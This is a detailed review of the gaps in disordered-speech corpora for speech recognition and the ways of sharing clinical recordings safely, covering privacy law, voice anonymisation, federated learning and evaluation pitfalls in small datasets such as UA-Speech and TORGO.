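Nineteen of the 31 corpora forbid redistribution, so CANDOR is not a new source of audio. Anyone who wants the recordings must still apply to each owner. Muller and colleagues plan to publish their code and a register listing each corpus and its terms.

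### Missing languages

English is the dominant language in every count, but its share depends on what is counted. Al-Marridi, Ulde and colleagues (2026), in *Speech and Language Disorders*, review corpora for 13 disorders, including autism and childhood language impairment as well as motor speech disorders. According to Muller and colleagues' summary, Al-Marridi's team screened 34,325 articles and found 48 corpora. Dysarthria was the most common condition, with 14 corpora. English appeared in 26 of the 48, and only three were multilingual.

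The review also reports only one database for each of the other languages, but Spanish has at least PC-GITA and NeuroVoz, and Italian has EasyCall and VOC-ALS. The finding probably reflects which corpora the search found. Euphonia is missing too, because the review concentrated on published descriptions of databases.

In CANDOR, 1,325 of the 2,057 dysarthric speakers (64%) speak English, and almost all of them come from SAP. Of the 821 speakers from outside SAP, 89 (11%) speak English. Small corpora in other languages are therefore more common than the 64% suggests, but no corpus on SAP's scale in another language is available to outsiders.

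Italian, Dutch and Spanish each have between 100 and 140 dysarthric speakers in CANDOR. French, Portuguese, Luganda, Ga, Tamil and Swahili each have fewer than 25, and Portuguese has only 0.4 hours. The inventory has no dysarthric speech in Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Japanese, though Euphonia has some Japanese and Hindi recordings.

### Missing conditions

The gaps are even wider for combinations of language and etiology. The table counts the dysarthric speakers in CANDOR's processed files, which include two fewer people than CANDOR's headline total.

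| Etiology | English | Other languages | Where the other speakers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 445 | 250 | All European languages except for one Swahili speaker |
| Cerebral palsy | 286 | 167 | Mandarin, Tamil and four African languages |
| ALS | 321 | 94 | 81 Italian; the rest German, French and Portuguese |
| Down syndrome | 165 | 1 | German |
| Stroke | 102 | 9 | Hungarian and Luganda |
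| Mixed, other or unknown | 3 | 212 | Mostly Dutch, Hungarian, Italian and German |

A developer can find recordings of Parkinson's disease in Spanish and of cerebral palsy in Mandarin, but not of Parkinson's disease in Mandarin or cerebral palsy in Spanish. The ALS row includes 81 Italian speakers, but all of them are in VOC-ALS, which has no words to transcribe. That leaves only 13 speakers of languages other than English whose recordings might help to train a recogniser for ALS.

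Hardly any of the non-English recordings are of people with stroke or Down syndrome. The mixed group may include some stroke patients. Wiafe and colleagues list stroke among the conditions in their Akan recordings, but CANDOR lists all of its Akan speakers under cerebral palsy. The Spanish YouTube recordings that López and colleagues collected would add only about eleven minutes.

The aphasia archive AphasiaBank covers 12 languages, and researchers request access by email, according to CLARIN's *Corpora of disordered speech*. For stuttering, *Our Collective Voices* describes 50 hours of Mandarin speech from 72 people, which researchers collected with StammerTalk, a community of Chinese speakers who stutter.

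### Missing ages and severities

SAP accepts only adults, and so did *EasyCall corpus*. Cerebral palsy and Down syndrome affect speech from childhood, but these collections offer little to developers who want to serve children with either condition. It is hard to say how little, because some corpora give full details of age and sex while others give none, according to Muller and colleagues. They also report that CANDOR can't support comparisons between age groups.

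Severely disordered speech is also scarce. *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (2024) reports that only 54 of the 253 people in the first SAP release had less than normal intelligibility, although clinicians rated the speech of 243 as less than fully natural. The release used in the 2025 challenge included more conditions, but *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) found that most of its intelligibility ratings were still at the mildest level.

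Muller and colleagues give severity counts for three test sets drawn largely from SAP and CDSD. Of 212 people with Parkinson's disease, four had severe dysarthria and nine had moderate dysarthria. Of 104 people with ALS, five had severe dysarthria and seven moderate, and of 60 people with cerebral palsy, nine had severe dysarthria and nine moderate. The distribution of severity across CANDOR is unknown because only 611 of its 2,057 speakers have a severity label.

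Researchers still use the 18-year-old UA-Speech corpus partly because its speakers' intelligibility ranges from very low to high. But it has only 16 speakers, who read single words. SAP is the most promising source that outsiders can use for recordings of severely affected people speaking whole sentences, but the rated subset that Moure and colleagues tested had only ten utterances at level 5.

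## Why are clinical recordings closed, and how can they be shared safely?

Hospitals and universities keep most recordings of disordered speech closed because a voice can identify the speaker and reveal an illness. Old consent forms, privacy law and the cost of collecting recordings are further reasons. A stranger is much less likely to identify an unnamed voice from among thousands of people than from among a few. Several ways of sharing recordings reduce this risk, but those that hide the speaker best tend to withhold or alter the sounds a speech recogniser needs to learn from.

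### What a voice gives away

Removing the name from a file does not make a recording anonymous, because the voice can still identify the speaker. Speaker verification software, which some banks use to check callers, converts each recording to a list of numbers and compares the lists. Researchers measure its accuracy by the equal error rate, the share of strangers it wrongly accepts at the setting where it wrongly rejects the same share of genuine speakers. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing, and a low rate means voices are easy to tell apart.

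In *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported an error rate of 0.89% for software verifying the identity of Germans with speech and voice disorders. The software had trained on 2,064 speakers and did equally well (0.90%) on a mixture of 3,000 healthy and disordered speakers, so the low rate doesn't show that a disorder makes people easier to identify. In groups of 85 adults, the error rate was 2.91% for dysarthria and 3.12% for healthy speech, a difference that could be due to chance. People with dysphonia, a disorder of the voice itself, were somewhat easier to identify, at 2.40%. Intelligibility had almost no correlation with the error rate, so unclear speech did not protect people from being identified.

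The sound of a recording can also reveal the speaker's disorder. Tayebi Arasteh, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing challenges in speaker anonymization to maintain utility while ensuring privacy*, trained software to distinguish people with dysarthria from healthy adults. Given one person from each group, it correctly identified which one had dysarthria about 97% of the time. Age may explain some of this result, because the people with dysarthria averaged 63 years old and the healthy adults 24.

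### Putting a name to a voice

*Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* (Wiepert, Malin and colleagues, 2024) simulated an attacker who has gathered named voices, perhaps from YouTube, and tries to match them to the unnamed voices in a shared collection. The attacker must compare every unnamed voice with every named one, so the number of comparisons is the product of the two group sizes. In the main experiments, five people were in both groups.

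In the smallest search, the software compared 163 unnamed speakers with 1,000 named ones, which the researchers round to 100,000 comparisons. It made 0.02 false matches for every true one, so about 98% of its matches were correct. In the largest search, with 1,000 unnamed and 6,000 named speakers (6 million comparisons), it made 1.41 false matches for every true one, and only about 41% of its matches were correct. It still found about two of the five people in the largest search, but false matches rose from almost none to nearly three, an increase of roughly one for every 2.5 million comparisons.

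Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is low when the search is large enough. Their results are less reassuring if the attacker can check each match by hand, which they did not simulate. A list of about five names, two of them correct, would give that attacker a useful starting point. However, the software had already trained on most of the same celebrity interviews, so the experiment probably overstates how well it would identify new voices.

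The type of recording also affects the risk that patients will be identified. A second set of experiments used recordings of 941 patients from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. When both the named and unnamed recordings were spoken sentences, there were 0.54 false matches for each true one. When the attacker had named sentences but the shared recordings were held vowels, there were 98.5. When both were vowels, there were 0.39. A hospital could release vowels at little risk, as long as nobody has a named collection of vowels to compare them with. Releasing vowels doesn't help with speech recognition, though, because it needs words and sentences, the kind of speech an attacker can most easily find online.

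An attacker who knows something about the speakers can try to identify them with fewer voice comparisons. If half of each group is male, comparing only men with men cuts 6 million comparisons to 1.5 million. An attacker could also collect voices from online groups for people with a particular disease. If participants tell others that they took part in a study, an attacker looking for one of them only has to compare that person's voice with the study's recordings.

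At the extreme, four corpora in the CANDOR inventory have only one speaker each. Muller and colleagues ran Wiepert's method on three of them. When the search included about 2,300 other speakers, 1.7–14% of the matches were correct for two of the people and 82% for the third. Because each corpus has only one speaker, nobody can tell whether the voice, the microphone or something else caused the difference. When the search covered only one candidate, nearly every match was correct.

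Muller and colleagues point out that an ordinary description of a clinical speech corpus can reveal who its speakers are. The country, diagnosis, clinic, study and date would together identify a person to anyone with the clinic's patient list, so the researchers published only the language and broad type of condition for these speakers.

The two research groups' figures can look inconsistent because the attackers used different settings. At the equal-error setting, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues calculate that someone looking for one person among 2,742 speakers would get about 110 wrong candidates. Wiepert's attacker used a much stricter setting, which gave few wrong candidates but missed three of the five people. A real attacker could choose either setting, depending on how many candidates they were willing to check.

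### Consent that does not stretch

Many clinical recordings come from ordinary appointments or from studies that asked permission for only one use. Mayo's recordings came from past speech assessments. An ethics board allowed Wiepert and colleagues to study them without asking the patients again, but Mayo does not share them with outsiders, even on request.

Muller and colleagues similarly note that ethics approval for one study does not automatically allow someone else to add its recordings to a larger corpus or release models trained on them. They hold individual consent records for only a few of their corpora and rely on the original owners for the rest. To get wider permission, owners would have to trace the speakers, and some of those with diseases such as ALS will have died.

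Asking new participants to agree to public release does not fully solve the problem either. Wiepert and colleagues argue that nobody can tell them how large the risk will be, because it will change as the software improves. They cite the warning example of face recognition, where companies have copied billions of photographs from public websites and sell searches of them. If someone builds a similar search service for voices, it will probably include any public clinical recordings, and a user with no interest in medical data could come across a patient by accident.

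### HIPAA and GDPR

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs patient information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A hospital can free data from HIPAA's restrictions either by deleting a fixed list of identifiers, which includes voiceprints, or by having an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. Deleting the voice would leave no speech to study, so Wiepert and colleagues consider the expert route for unmodified speech. Their experiments provide some figures for judging that risk, which depends on how many named voices an attacker might have.

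The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health information as a special category. To use it, an organisation needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as research with safeguards. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous data, but a disguised voice is still personal data if someone could reasonably reverse the disguise. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues mention this concern about methods that let a trusted party recover the original voice.

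### Why SAP cannot recruit in three states

The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) accepts adults from most of the United States but excludes residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington, who make up about 15% of Americans. The University of Illinois, which runs the project, therefore cannot recruit people who live around its own campus, where it recorded its older UA-Speech corpus.

The Speech Accessibility Project attributes the exclusion to "their state privacy laws" but does not name the laws. The most likely candidates are laws on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Husch Blackwell's *2024 State Biometric Privacy Law Tracker* (2024) lists the same three states as the ones that regulate how private organisations collect and use biometric information. The details below come partly from BCLP's *US biometric laws and pending legislation tracker* and Chambers' *Data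 Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

| State | Law | Main rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Biometric Information Privacy Act, 2008 | Written consent before collection | Individuals can sue for $1,000–5,000 per violation |
| Texas | Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act | No sale or disclosure, with exceptions; destruction within a year after the purpose ends | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
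| Washington | Chapter 19.375 of the state code | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use, before adding an identifier to a commercial database | Attorney general |
| Washington | My Health My Data Act | Consent rules for health data, including data that HIPAA does not cover | Attorney general and individuals |

These laws do not clearly forbid what SAP does. The Illinois law applies to private organisations, which include the five companies that receive the recordings but not the university, which is public. A recording also differs from a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify a person, and SAP's users promise not to identify anyone. Washington's biometric law excludes audio recordings. The state's My Health My Data Act has a broader definition that includes some voice recordings, but its main rules took effect only in March 2024, and SAP was already excluding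 Washington that January. The exclusion therefore looks like caution about lawsuits rather than compliance with a clear ban.

Such caution made financial sense, especially in Illinois. In the American chapter of the Chambers guide, Libin, Rice and colleagues count more than 2,000 cases under the Illinois law, some of them about voice recognition. Workplace Privacy Report explains that after a 2023 court decision, each scan or transmission could count as a separate violation. If 100 people in Illinois had each made 400 recordings and a court had treated every recording as a violation, the damages would have started at $40 million. A 2024 amendment limited claims to one violation per person for each method of collection, which would reduce the damages for the same 100 people to between $100,000 and $500,000, plus legal fees.

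Even after the amendment, the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) still barred residents of all three states when it opened its latest recruitment phase in May. It hopes to recruit Canadians soon.

The power to sue also gives the Illinois law its force, according to Michael Karanicolas, a legal scholar at Dalhousie University (Michigan Public, 2025). The law was intended to stop companies from collecting voices without permission, but it has also kept disabled people from contributing theirs when they wanted to. An exception for research that requires written consent and bans identifying the speakers could let them take part without weakening the rule for everyone else.

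### Time, money and ownership

The Speech Accessibility Project paid each participant $180 in three instalments, according to its *Voice recognition project recruiting adults with cerebral palsy* (2024). At that rate, paying 2,000 people would cost $360,000, excluding staff, software and transcription. Some potential participants associated research with bad experiences. What worked for one condition did not work for another, so the project changed the prompts and recording software for different groups. Staff at partner organisations often helped people start, sorted out problems and reminded them to continue.

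A company that has paid to collect speech recordings has a reason to keep them to itself. Privacy and commercial advantage could each explain why Google keeps its Project Euphonia recordings closed, and outsiders can't tell which matters more. The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) spreads the cost among five competing companies.

### Sharing under contract

A data use agreement limits who has the recordings and makes any attempt to identify a speaker a breach of contract, but it does not hide the speaker's voice. The Speech Accessibility Project, for example, prohibits users from passing on recordings or identifying speakers. If a participant withdraws, the project emails its users and tells them to remove that person's data. The university then depends on each user to find and delete every copy.

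SAP's contract lets users publish or sell models they train on its recordings, and Muller and colleagues report that this right continues after the agreement ends. So if a participant withdraws, users must delete the recordings but can apparently keep a model trained on them.

Other contracts are much stricter. One in CANDOR prohibits "any derived data . . . for any purpose", which could include a trained model. Another allows scientific research and tests of methods but no clinical or commercial use. Anyone who trains a model on several corpora has to satisfy the terms of all of them.

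Researchers also need to find out which recordings exist and whom to ask for them. DELAD, the Database Enterprise for Language And speech Disorders, helps them find and share corpora across institutions and countries. It reports covering 13 languages. Muller and colleagues plan to forward requests for restricted recordings to the owners, who would decide on access.

### Keeping the audio at home

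An owner can also let outsiders test a recogniser without giving them the audio. The outsiders upload their recogniser to a private server, which runs it on the hidden recordings and returns only the scores, as in the 2025 SAP challenge. This protects the speakers and keeps the test recordings out of training sets. But outsiders can't train on the recordings or listen to the ones their recogniser got wrong, so they learn how often it fails and little about why.

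To make closed tests easier to check, Muller and colleagues plan to publish coded speaker labels, recording lengths and digital fingerprints of the transcripts. Other researchers could use these to confirm that no test speaker was in the training set, without receiving a recording or a transcript.

Releasing a trained model without the audio gives developers more to work with, because they can use the model or train it further. The main danger is that the model may have memorised some of its training data. Muller and colleagues would release a model only after testing whether someone could extract recordings or text from it. They have not yet reported such a test or released any models. They would also withhold personal models of anyone who is the only speaker in a corpus. Wiepert and colleagues don't share models trained on the Mayo recordings either.

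Muller and colleagues are stricter about altered recordings, which often replace the speaker's voice with a healthy person's but keep the words, timing and pronunciation. They apply the original's restrictions to the altered version because they consider it the same recording in another voice. Otherwise, anyone could turn closed recordings into open ones by running them through a voice converter.

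### Disguising the voice

Voice anonymisation tries to change who a speaker sounds like without changing the words. One method uses the McAdams coefficient. Software cuts the recording into short frames and finds the resonances of the mouth and throat in each frame, which help to give a voice its character. It represents the frequency of each resonance as an angle φ, measured in radians, and replaces it with

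φ′ = φ^α

where α is the coefficient. At 16,000 measurements a second and α = 0.8, a resonance at 500 Hz moves up to about 690 Hz, and one at 3,500 Hz moves down to about 3,280 Hz. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues chose α at random between 0.75 and 0.90, because lower values damaged the sound and higher ones hardly disguised it.

Their 2024 study compared this with a method that shifts the pitch and then rebuilds the sound with a neural network. The table shows the results for people with dysarthria. The last column shows how often software ranked a person with dysarthria above a healthy one, where 50% is chance.

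| Version of the recordings | Equal error rate | Detection of dysarthria |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.80% | 97.3% |
| Rebuilt by the network, pitch unchanged | 7.48% | 96.5% |
| Pitch shifted and rebuilt | 30.72% | 90.6% |
| McAdams | 36.59% | 94.9% |
| McAdams, against an informed attacker | 7.08% | – |

The McAdams method appears to protect speakers well in every row but the last, where the attacker knew the method and trained the verification software on both disguised and ordinary voices. At the equal-error setting, a search among the collection's 355 people with dysarthria would give an uninformed attacker about 130 wrong candidates, but an informed one only about 25. Anyone can look up a published method, so the lower figure is the safer guide. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) reports that the risk also varies with the attacker's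 software, the disguise and the amount of speech, so an owner can't assume that a disguise that passed one test will withstand a different attack.

The method also alters some of the clinical information. In recordings of Spanish speakers, some with Parkinson's disease and some healthy, predictions of how long a person could hold a sound correlated with the true values at 0.71 before the disguise and 0.42 after it. This is a large drop, although Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe it as a slight reduction in some clinical signs. The result for dysarthria in the table is hard to interpret because of the difference in age. If the software was partly detecting older voices, it could still do so after the disguise, even if signs of the disorder had faded.

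In *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech*, Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025) played ten listeners original and anonymized recordings of 180 people. The listeners correctly identified the anonymized version 91% of the time, and 96% for speakers with dysarthria. They rated the quality of the originals at 79 out of 100 and the anonymized versions at 49.

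After the voices were disguised, an experienced clinician gave 26 of the 30 people with dysarthria the same severity grade as before, and the other four moved by only one step. This is encouraging, but the clinician had heard no disorder in 16 of the 30 original recordings, so the test provides little evidence about severe dysarthria. The disguise also made some healthy people sound ill. The clinician gave a mild grade to 14 of the 60 healthy speakers after hearing their disguised recordings, partly because the added noise resembled hoarseness.

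None of these studies tested whether disguised dysarthric speech can train a good recogniser. Most standard tests of anonymisers don't show this either, because they run a recogniser on LibriSpeech audiobooks, which contain typical speech. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.14 between recognition accuracy and how intelligible people found anonymised speech.

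Disguising a speaker's voice more strongly can remove the speech patterns a recogniser needs to learn. For example, software can transcribe a recording and then read the text aloud in a synthetic voice. *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (2026) summarises earlier work in which this method hid the speaker's identity well but also removed all stuttering. The synthetic recordings would protect people who don't want strangers to hear them stutter, but they can't be used to train a recogniser to handle stuttering.

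### Federated learning

In federated learning, the recordings stay where they are and the model travels. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends back the model's updated numbers. A central server averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data:

new model = (n₁/N) × model₁ + (n₂/N) × model₂ + …

Here n₁ is the amount of data at the first hospital and N is the total. The server then sends out the new model for another round.

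Federated learning suits typical speech better than disordered speech. Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Dysarthric and Elderly Speech Recognition*, warn that it makes the shortage of data and the differences between speakers harder to deal with. Each copy of the model learns from a few unusual voices, and an average of the copies may fit none of them well. Limiting how much the copies could differ cut the word error rate by at most 0.55 percentage points.

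The next step was to let speakers keep partly separate models. Zhong, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* that this improved results by up to 0.99 percentage points on UA-Speech and 0.56 on TORGO. Judging by the percentages they give, error rates fell from about 31.4% to 30.4% and from about 11.8% to 11.3%. These figures compare one federated system with another, so they don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by not pooling its recordings. UA-Speech and TORGO are also small corpora that researchers can already obtain. A trial across several hospitals with closed recordings would better test whether the method makes new data usable.

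### Open recordings from Ghana, Kenya and Uganda

Researchers at the University of Ghana released the first open collection of disordered speech in Akan. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages* (Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues, 2025) sets out their method for other groups to copy and provides free tools.

*UGAkan-ImpairedSpeechData* (Abdulai, Salihs and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dataset of impaired speech was made. Volunteers in towns and villages learned the project's aim, gave consent and practised on at least ten pictures. They then described pictures of familiar subjects in their own words, using a phone app that let them record only when it detected no background noise. At least two people transcribed each recording separately and settled any differences, keeping repetitions and stuttering in the text. The dataset has 14,312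 recordings, totalling 50 hours. About half of that time comes from people with cerebral palsy, and most of the rest from people who stutter.

The Centre for Digital Language Inclusion (CDLI), based at University College London, has done similar work with local partners. It has published recordings of disordered speech in Ga, Luganda, Swahili, and Kenyan and Ugandan English, along with versions of Whisper trained on most of them. In Kenya, 52 people with speech impairments had contributed by November 2025. In *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) tailored for African languages and speech diversity* (2025), the Global Disability Innovation Hub promises to release all the data, models and tools. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helps pay for this open work, but Google keeps its own Euphonia recordings closed.

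The Akan collection also shows that an open licence can permit uses the speakers never agreed to. Its consent form allows only the training of speech recognisers, but the licence would let a company use the recordings to build software that detects cerebral palsy from a voice. Someone who saw only the licence would not know that the speakers had not agreed to this.

Withdrawal is also harder when recordings are public, because nobody has a list of everyone who has copied them, whereas SAP has a list of the organisations it needs to email. Muller and colleagues also found that one speaker label in the Akan collection covers recordings not attributed to a particular person. If one of those speakers asked to withdraw, the university might not be able to find all of their recordings, even in its own copy.

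### Who should decide?

Salihs and colleagues, like CDLI, support open release because it lets local developers build recognisers for languages that large companies have neglected. The case for open release is strongest where almost no other recordings exist. With open recordings, a student in Accra can start work the same day, without needing a lawyer or a university that can sign a contract. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also favour larger public collections, provided the voices are disguised, because each extra speaker makes any one person harder to identify. However, the African collections are small, and a neighbour may recognise a distinctive voice without any software.

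Most owners of large clinical collections, including SAP, prefer controlled access. Wiepert and colleagues want policymakers to weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks, and doubt that owners can just remove names and release the files without further oversight. Muller, who has motor neurone disease, also leaves decisions about restricted recordings to the owners. Controlled access gives owners some power to stop misuse, but it favours organisations with the staff to negotiate contracts, and the speakers usually have no say in who gets access.

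Community control would let the speakers, or an organisation they trust, decide who can use their recordings. Wiepert and colleagues mention one form, a data trust, in which an independent body manages the data on behalf of the speakers. They did not test the idea, and examples for disordered speech are scarce. SAP's partner charities helped design the recording process, but the university handles requests for the data. The Ghanaian volunteers took part in a community project, but their community could no longer decide who used the files once they were public.

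Karanicolas's criticism of privacy law supports giving a community a continuing role. He argues that consent protects people poorly because nobody reads the terms they accept. This applies more to phone apps than to studies in which a researcher explains the form, but even a careful explanation can't cover uses nobody has thought of yet. A trust could consider those uses as they arise. It would need money and staff for as long as the recordings exist and would have to settle disagreements among speakers.

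New collections can avoid part of the problem by asking each speaker for separate consent to recogniser training, medical research, commercial use and public release. Recordings from speakers who agree to all four could go into an open set, and the rest could stay under contract or with a trust. The open set might over-represent people with mild disorders or little fear of stigma, so developers would still need the closed recordings to test whether their systems work for everyone else.

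## How can small speech collections give misleading results?

Large collections are hard to obtain, so many researchers still use UA-Speech, which has 16 speakers with dysarthria, and TORGO, which has eight. Results from corpora this small can be wrong by tens of percentage points. The patients' recordings may be noisier than the healthy speakers', the test may reuse sentences or people from the training data, and a handful of speakers may not represent other people with dysarthria. Combining small corpora is also difficult, because "mild" and "severe" mean different things in each.

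### Learning the room instead of the speech

Researchers have often used these two corpora to build classifiers, programs that decide from a recording whether the speaker has dysarthria. If the patients' recordings contain more background noise than the healthy speakers', a classifier can get the right answer from the noise alone.

In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) separated the parts of each recording that contained speech from the parts that did not. They trained seven classifiers on each kind of audio and tested them on speakers left out of training. On UA-Speech, six of the seven identified 84.5–100% of speakers correctly from the parts without speech, and none did better with speech. On TORGO, one classifier identified every speaker correctly from the parts without speech, but only 71% from the parts with speech.

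The dysarthric speakers' recordings also had a lower signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the level of the speech with that of the background, than the other group's. The difference was about 11 decibels in UA-Speech and 6 decibels in TORGO. A weak voice also lowers this ratio, so the room and equipment may not explain all of the difference. Testing on new speakers didn't solve the problem, because a new patient's recordings had the same kind of noise.

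Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, found the same fault in TORGO. One of their classifiers had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on whole recordings. Noise-removal software lowered the score on silence to 0.71. Making all the recordings equally loud did not help, and another version of the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence. These scores are rough because a fifth of TORGO's speakers is only three people.

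The Spanish corpus NeuroVoz did better. Its creators used the same equipment and conditions to record people with and without Parkinson's disease. After noise removal, classifiers scored 0.48–0.62 on the silences and 0.68–0.74 on whole recordings, so they were probably using some of the speech.

Speech recognition is less vulnerable to this fault, because background noise doesn't reveal which word someone said. Schu and colleagues point out that varied recording conditions can help developers build a robust recogniser. But noisy speech is harder to transcribe, so noise may account for part of the gap in word error rate (WER) between patients and healthy speakers in these corpora.

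### Sentences the system has already seen

TORGO's speakers all read from the same set of words and sentences. This helps researchers compare how different people say the same thing, but it can make tests of recognisers misleading. Researchers usually train a recogniser on all but one of the speakers and test it on the one left out. The test speaker is new to the recogniser, but 95.7–100% of what that person says is also said by speakers in the training data.

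In *Enhancing AAC Software for Dysarthric Speakers in e-Health Settings*, Hui, Zhang and Mohan (2024) trained a language model to correct a speech recogniser's mistakes. The model correctly changed "u' wal awarke youar gread fap" to "you wished to know all about my grandfather", but they noticed that it did so only because it had memorised the sentence.

A program assigned each prompt to either the training set or the test set, discarding as few recordings as possible. The table shows the word error rate (WER) on the same test recordings before and after removing the overlap in prompts between the two sets.

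| TORGO speaker | Severity | Prompts shared with training | No shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F04 | Mild | 4.5% | 45.1% |
| M03 | Mild | 3.8% | 45.2% |
| F03 | Moderate | 25.4% | 65.1% |
| M05 | Moderate to severe | 56.2% | 90.4% |
| F01 | Severe | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| M01 | Severe | 43.3% | 85.1% |
| M02 | Severe | 55.2% | 90.4% |
| M04 | Severe | 65.8% | 93.8% |

Memorised prompts may not explain the whole increase. Removing the overlap also removed about a third of the training recordings. The model, a version of wav2vec 2.0, had not trained on any transcribed English apart from TORGO, so it had to spell many words that were missing from its training transcripts. A recogniser with broader training would probably lose less accuracy.

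A language model can cause the same error without receiving any audio. Yue, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used an older type of recogniser with a separate language model in *Exploring appropriate acoustic and language modelling choices for continuous dysarthric speech recognition*. The word error rate on sentences from mildly affected speakers was 2.0% when the language model was trained on TORGO's sentences and 38.4% when it was trained on audiobook texts.

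UA-Speech has the same weakness, because every speaker reads the same word list. Researchers can keep the training and test sets from sharing words if they discard some recordings, although *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) calls such a split impossible. *A Multi-modal Approach to Dysarthria Detection and Severity Assessment* (2024) describes a test on UA-Speech in which both the speakers and the words were new.

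### Speakers the system has already heard

UA-Speech consists of three blocks. Every speaker reads the same 155 words in each block, plus 100 less common words that change from block to block. In a widely used test, researchers train a recogniser on blocks 1 and 3 from everyone and block 2 from the healthy speakers, then test it on block 2 from the speakers with dysarthria. The training data therefore includes recordings of every test speaker saying 61% of the test words, and of healthy speakers saying the rest. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) still uses this split.

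Aboeitta and colleagues used a similar split, without the healthy speakers, and described it as speaker-independent. But their best WER on UA-Speech, 26%, estimates performance for people who have already recorded hundreds of words for the system. That makes it a fair test of a personalised product, but not of one that must work for strangers. The difference can be large, as Raja and colleagues found when they swapped two men's personal models, though that is an extreme case because each model had learned from only one person.

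Software can also rate severity more easily when it has already been trained on a speaker's voice. If a program has learned that a particular voice belongs to someone with severe dysarthria, it can rate new recordings of that person correctly just by recognising the voice. *A study on the impact of Self-Supervised Learning on automatic dysarthric speech* (2023) warns that this may have inflated many of the accuracies reported in earlier work.

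*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), a study of depression detection, uses a good method for measuring how including test speakers in the training data affects accuracy. It compares two training sets of 5,117 speech segments each, one with no segments from the test speakers and one with 714. Because the sets are the same size, extra data can't explain a difference in accuracy. Published experiments of this kind on dysarthric speech recognition are hard to find.

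Splitting a collection by speaker label may not keep the training and test recordings separate. In the Akan collection from Ghana, Muller and colleagues found 339 recordings that appeared under more than one speaker label, so the same recording could end up in both sets.

### Too few speakers

Even a test with new speakers and new sentences says little about other people if it includes only a few. Suppose a recogniser has WERs of 20%, 30%, 60% and 90% on four people. The average is 50%. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the average for all similar speakers might plausibly be from that figure:

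average ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of speakers and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much they differ and is 31.6 points in this example. The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in s and is 3.18 for four speakers. The margin is 3.18 × 31.6 / 2, or about 50 points, so the interval runs from about 0% to 100% and we learn almost nothing about the average from the test.

With the same average and spread, the interval would be about 33–67% for 16 speakers and 44–56% for 100. A thousand more recordings from the same four speakers would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from differences between people. The formula also assumes that speakers' error rates roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only four speakers.

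Real results have the same problem. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* tests a version of Whisper trained on Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) recordings and reports its word error rate (WER) for each of TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers. The eight rates average 39.6%, and the formula gives an interval of about 16–63%.

Muller and colleagues tested a Mandarin recogniser on 7,492 utterances from only seven people, one of whom supplied 5,443. The character error rate was 33.7%. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew seven speakers at random, allowing the same speaker to be drawn more than once, and recalculated the error rate each time. This gave an interval of 16.8–59.6%.

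Small groups are more useful for comparing two systems. Suppose a second recogniser makes fewer errors on each of the four people in the example, by 5, 4, 6 and 5 percentage points. The average improvement is 5 points, with a narrow interval of about 3.7–6.3 because the improvements are similar even though the error rates are not. Comparisons on small groups can still be inconclusive. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* compares ways of fine-tuning a recogniser, using five new speakers from UA-Speech. Most of the differences were clear, but the main question, whether to adjust only the model's upper layers or all of them, remained unresolved.

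### Why severity labels cannot be pooled

Combining corpora would provide more speakers at each level of severity if the levels were comparable across corpora. Only 15 of the 61 corpora in the CANDOR inventory have severity labels, and Muller and colleagues found that those labels came from five kinds of clinical instrument and from computer models.

| Source of the label | What it measures | Corpora |
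|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility score | How much listeners understand | Eight, including TORGO, UA-Speech and part of SAP |
| Perceptual rating | Listeners' or clinicians' impression of severity | Two |
| Speech item of the UPDRS, a Parkinson's scale | Speech impairment as a clinician perceives it | PC-GITA |
| ABDAS | Patients' own view of how well they speak and swallow | VOC-ALS |
| GRBAS | Voice quality | NeuroVoz |
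| Computer model | The model's estimate of severity | Two, including CDSD |

Clinicians could rate someone with a very harsh voice but precise consonants as severe for voice quality and mild for intelligibility. To convert one scale into another, researchers would need people rated on both, and CANDOR has none.

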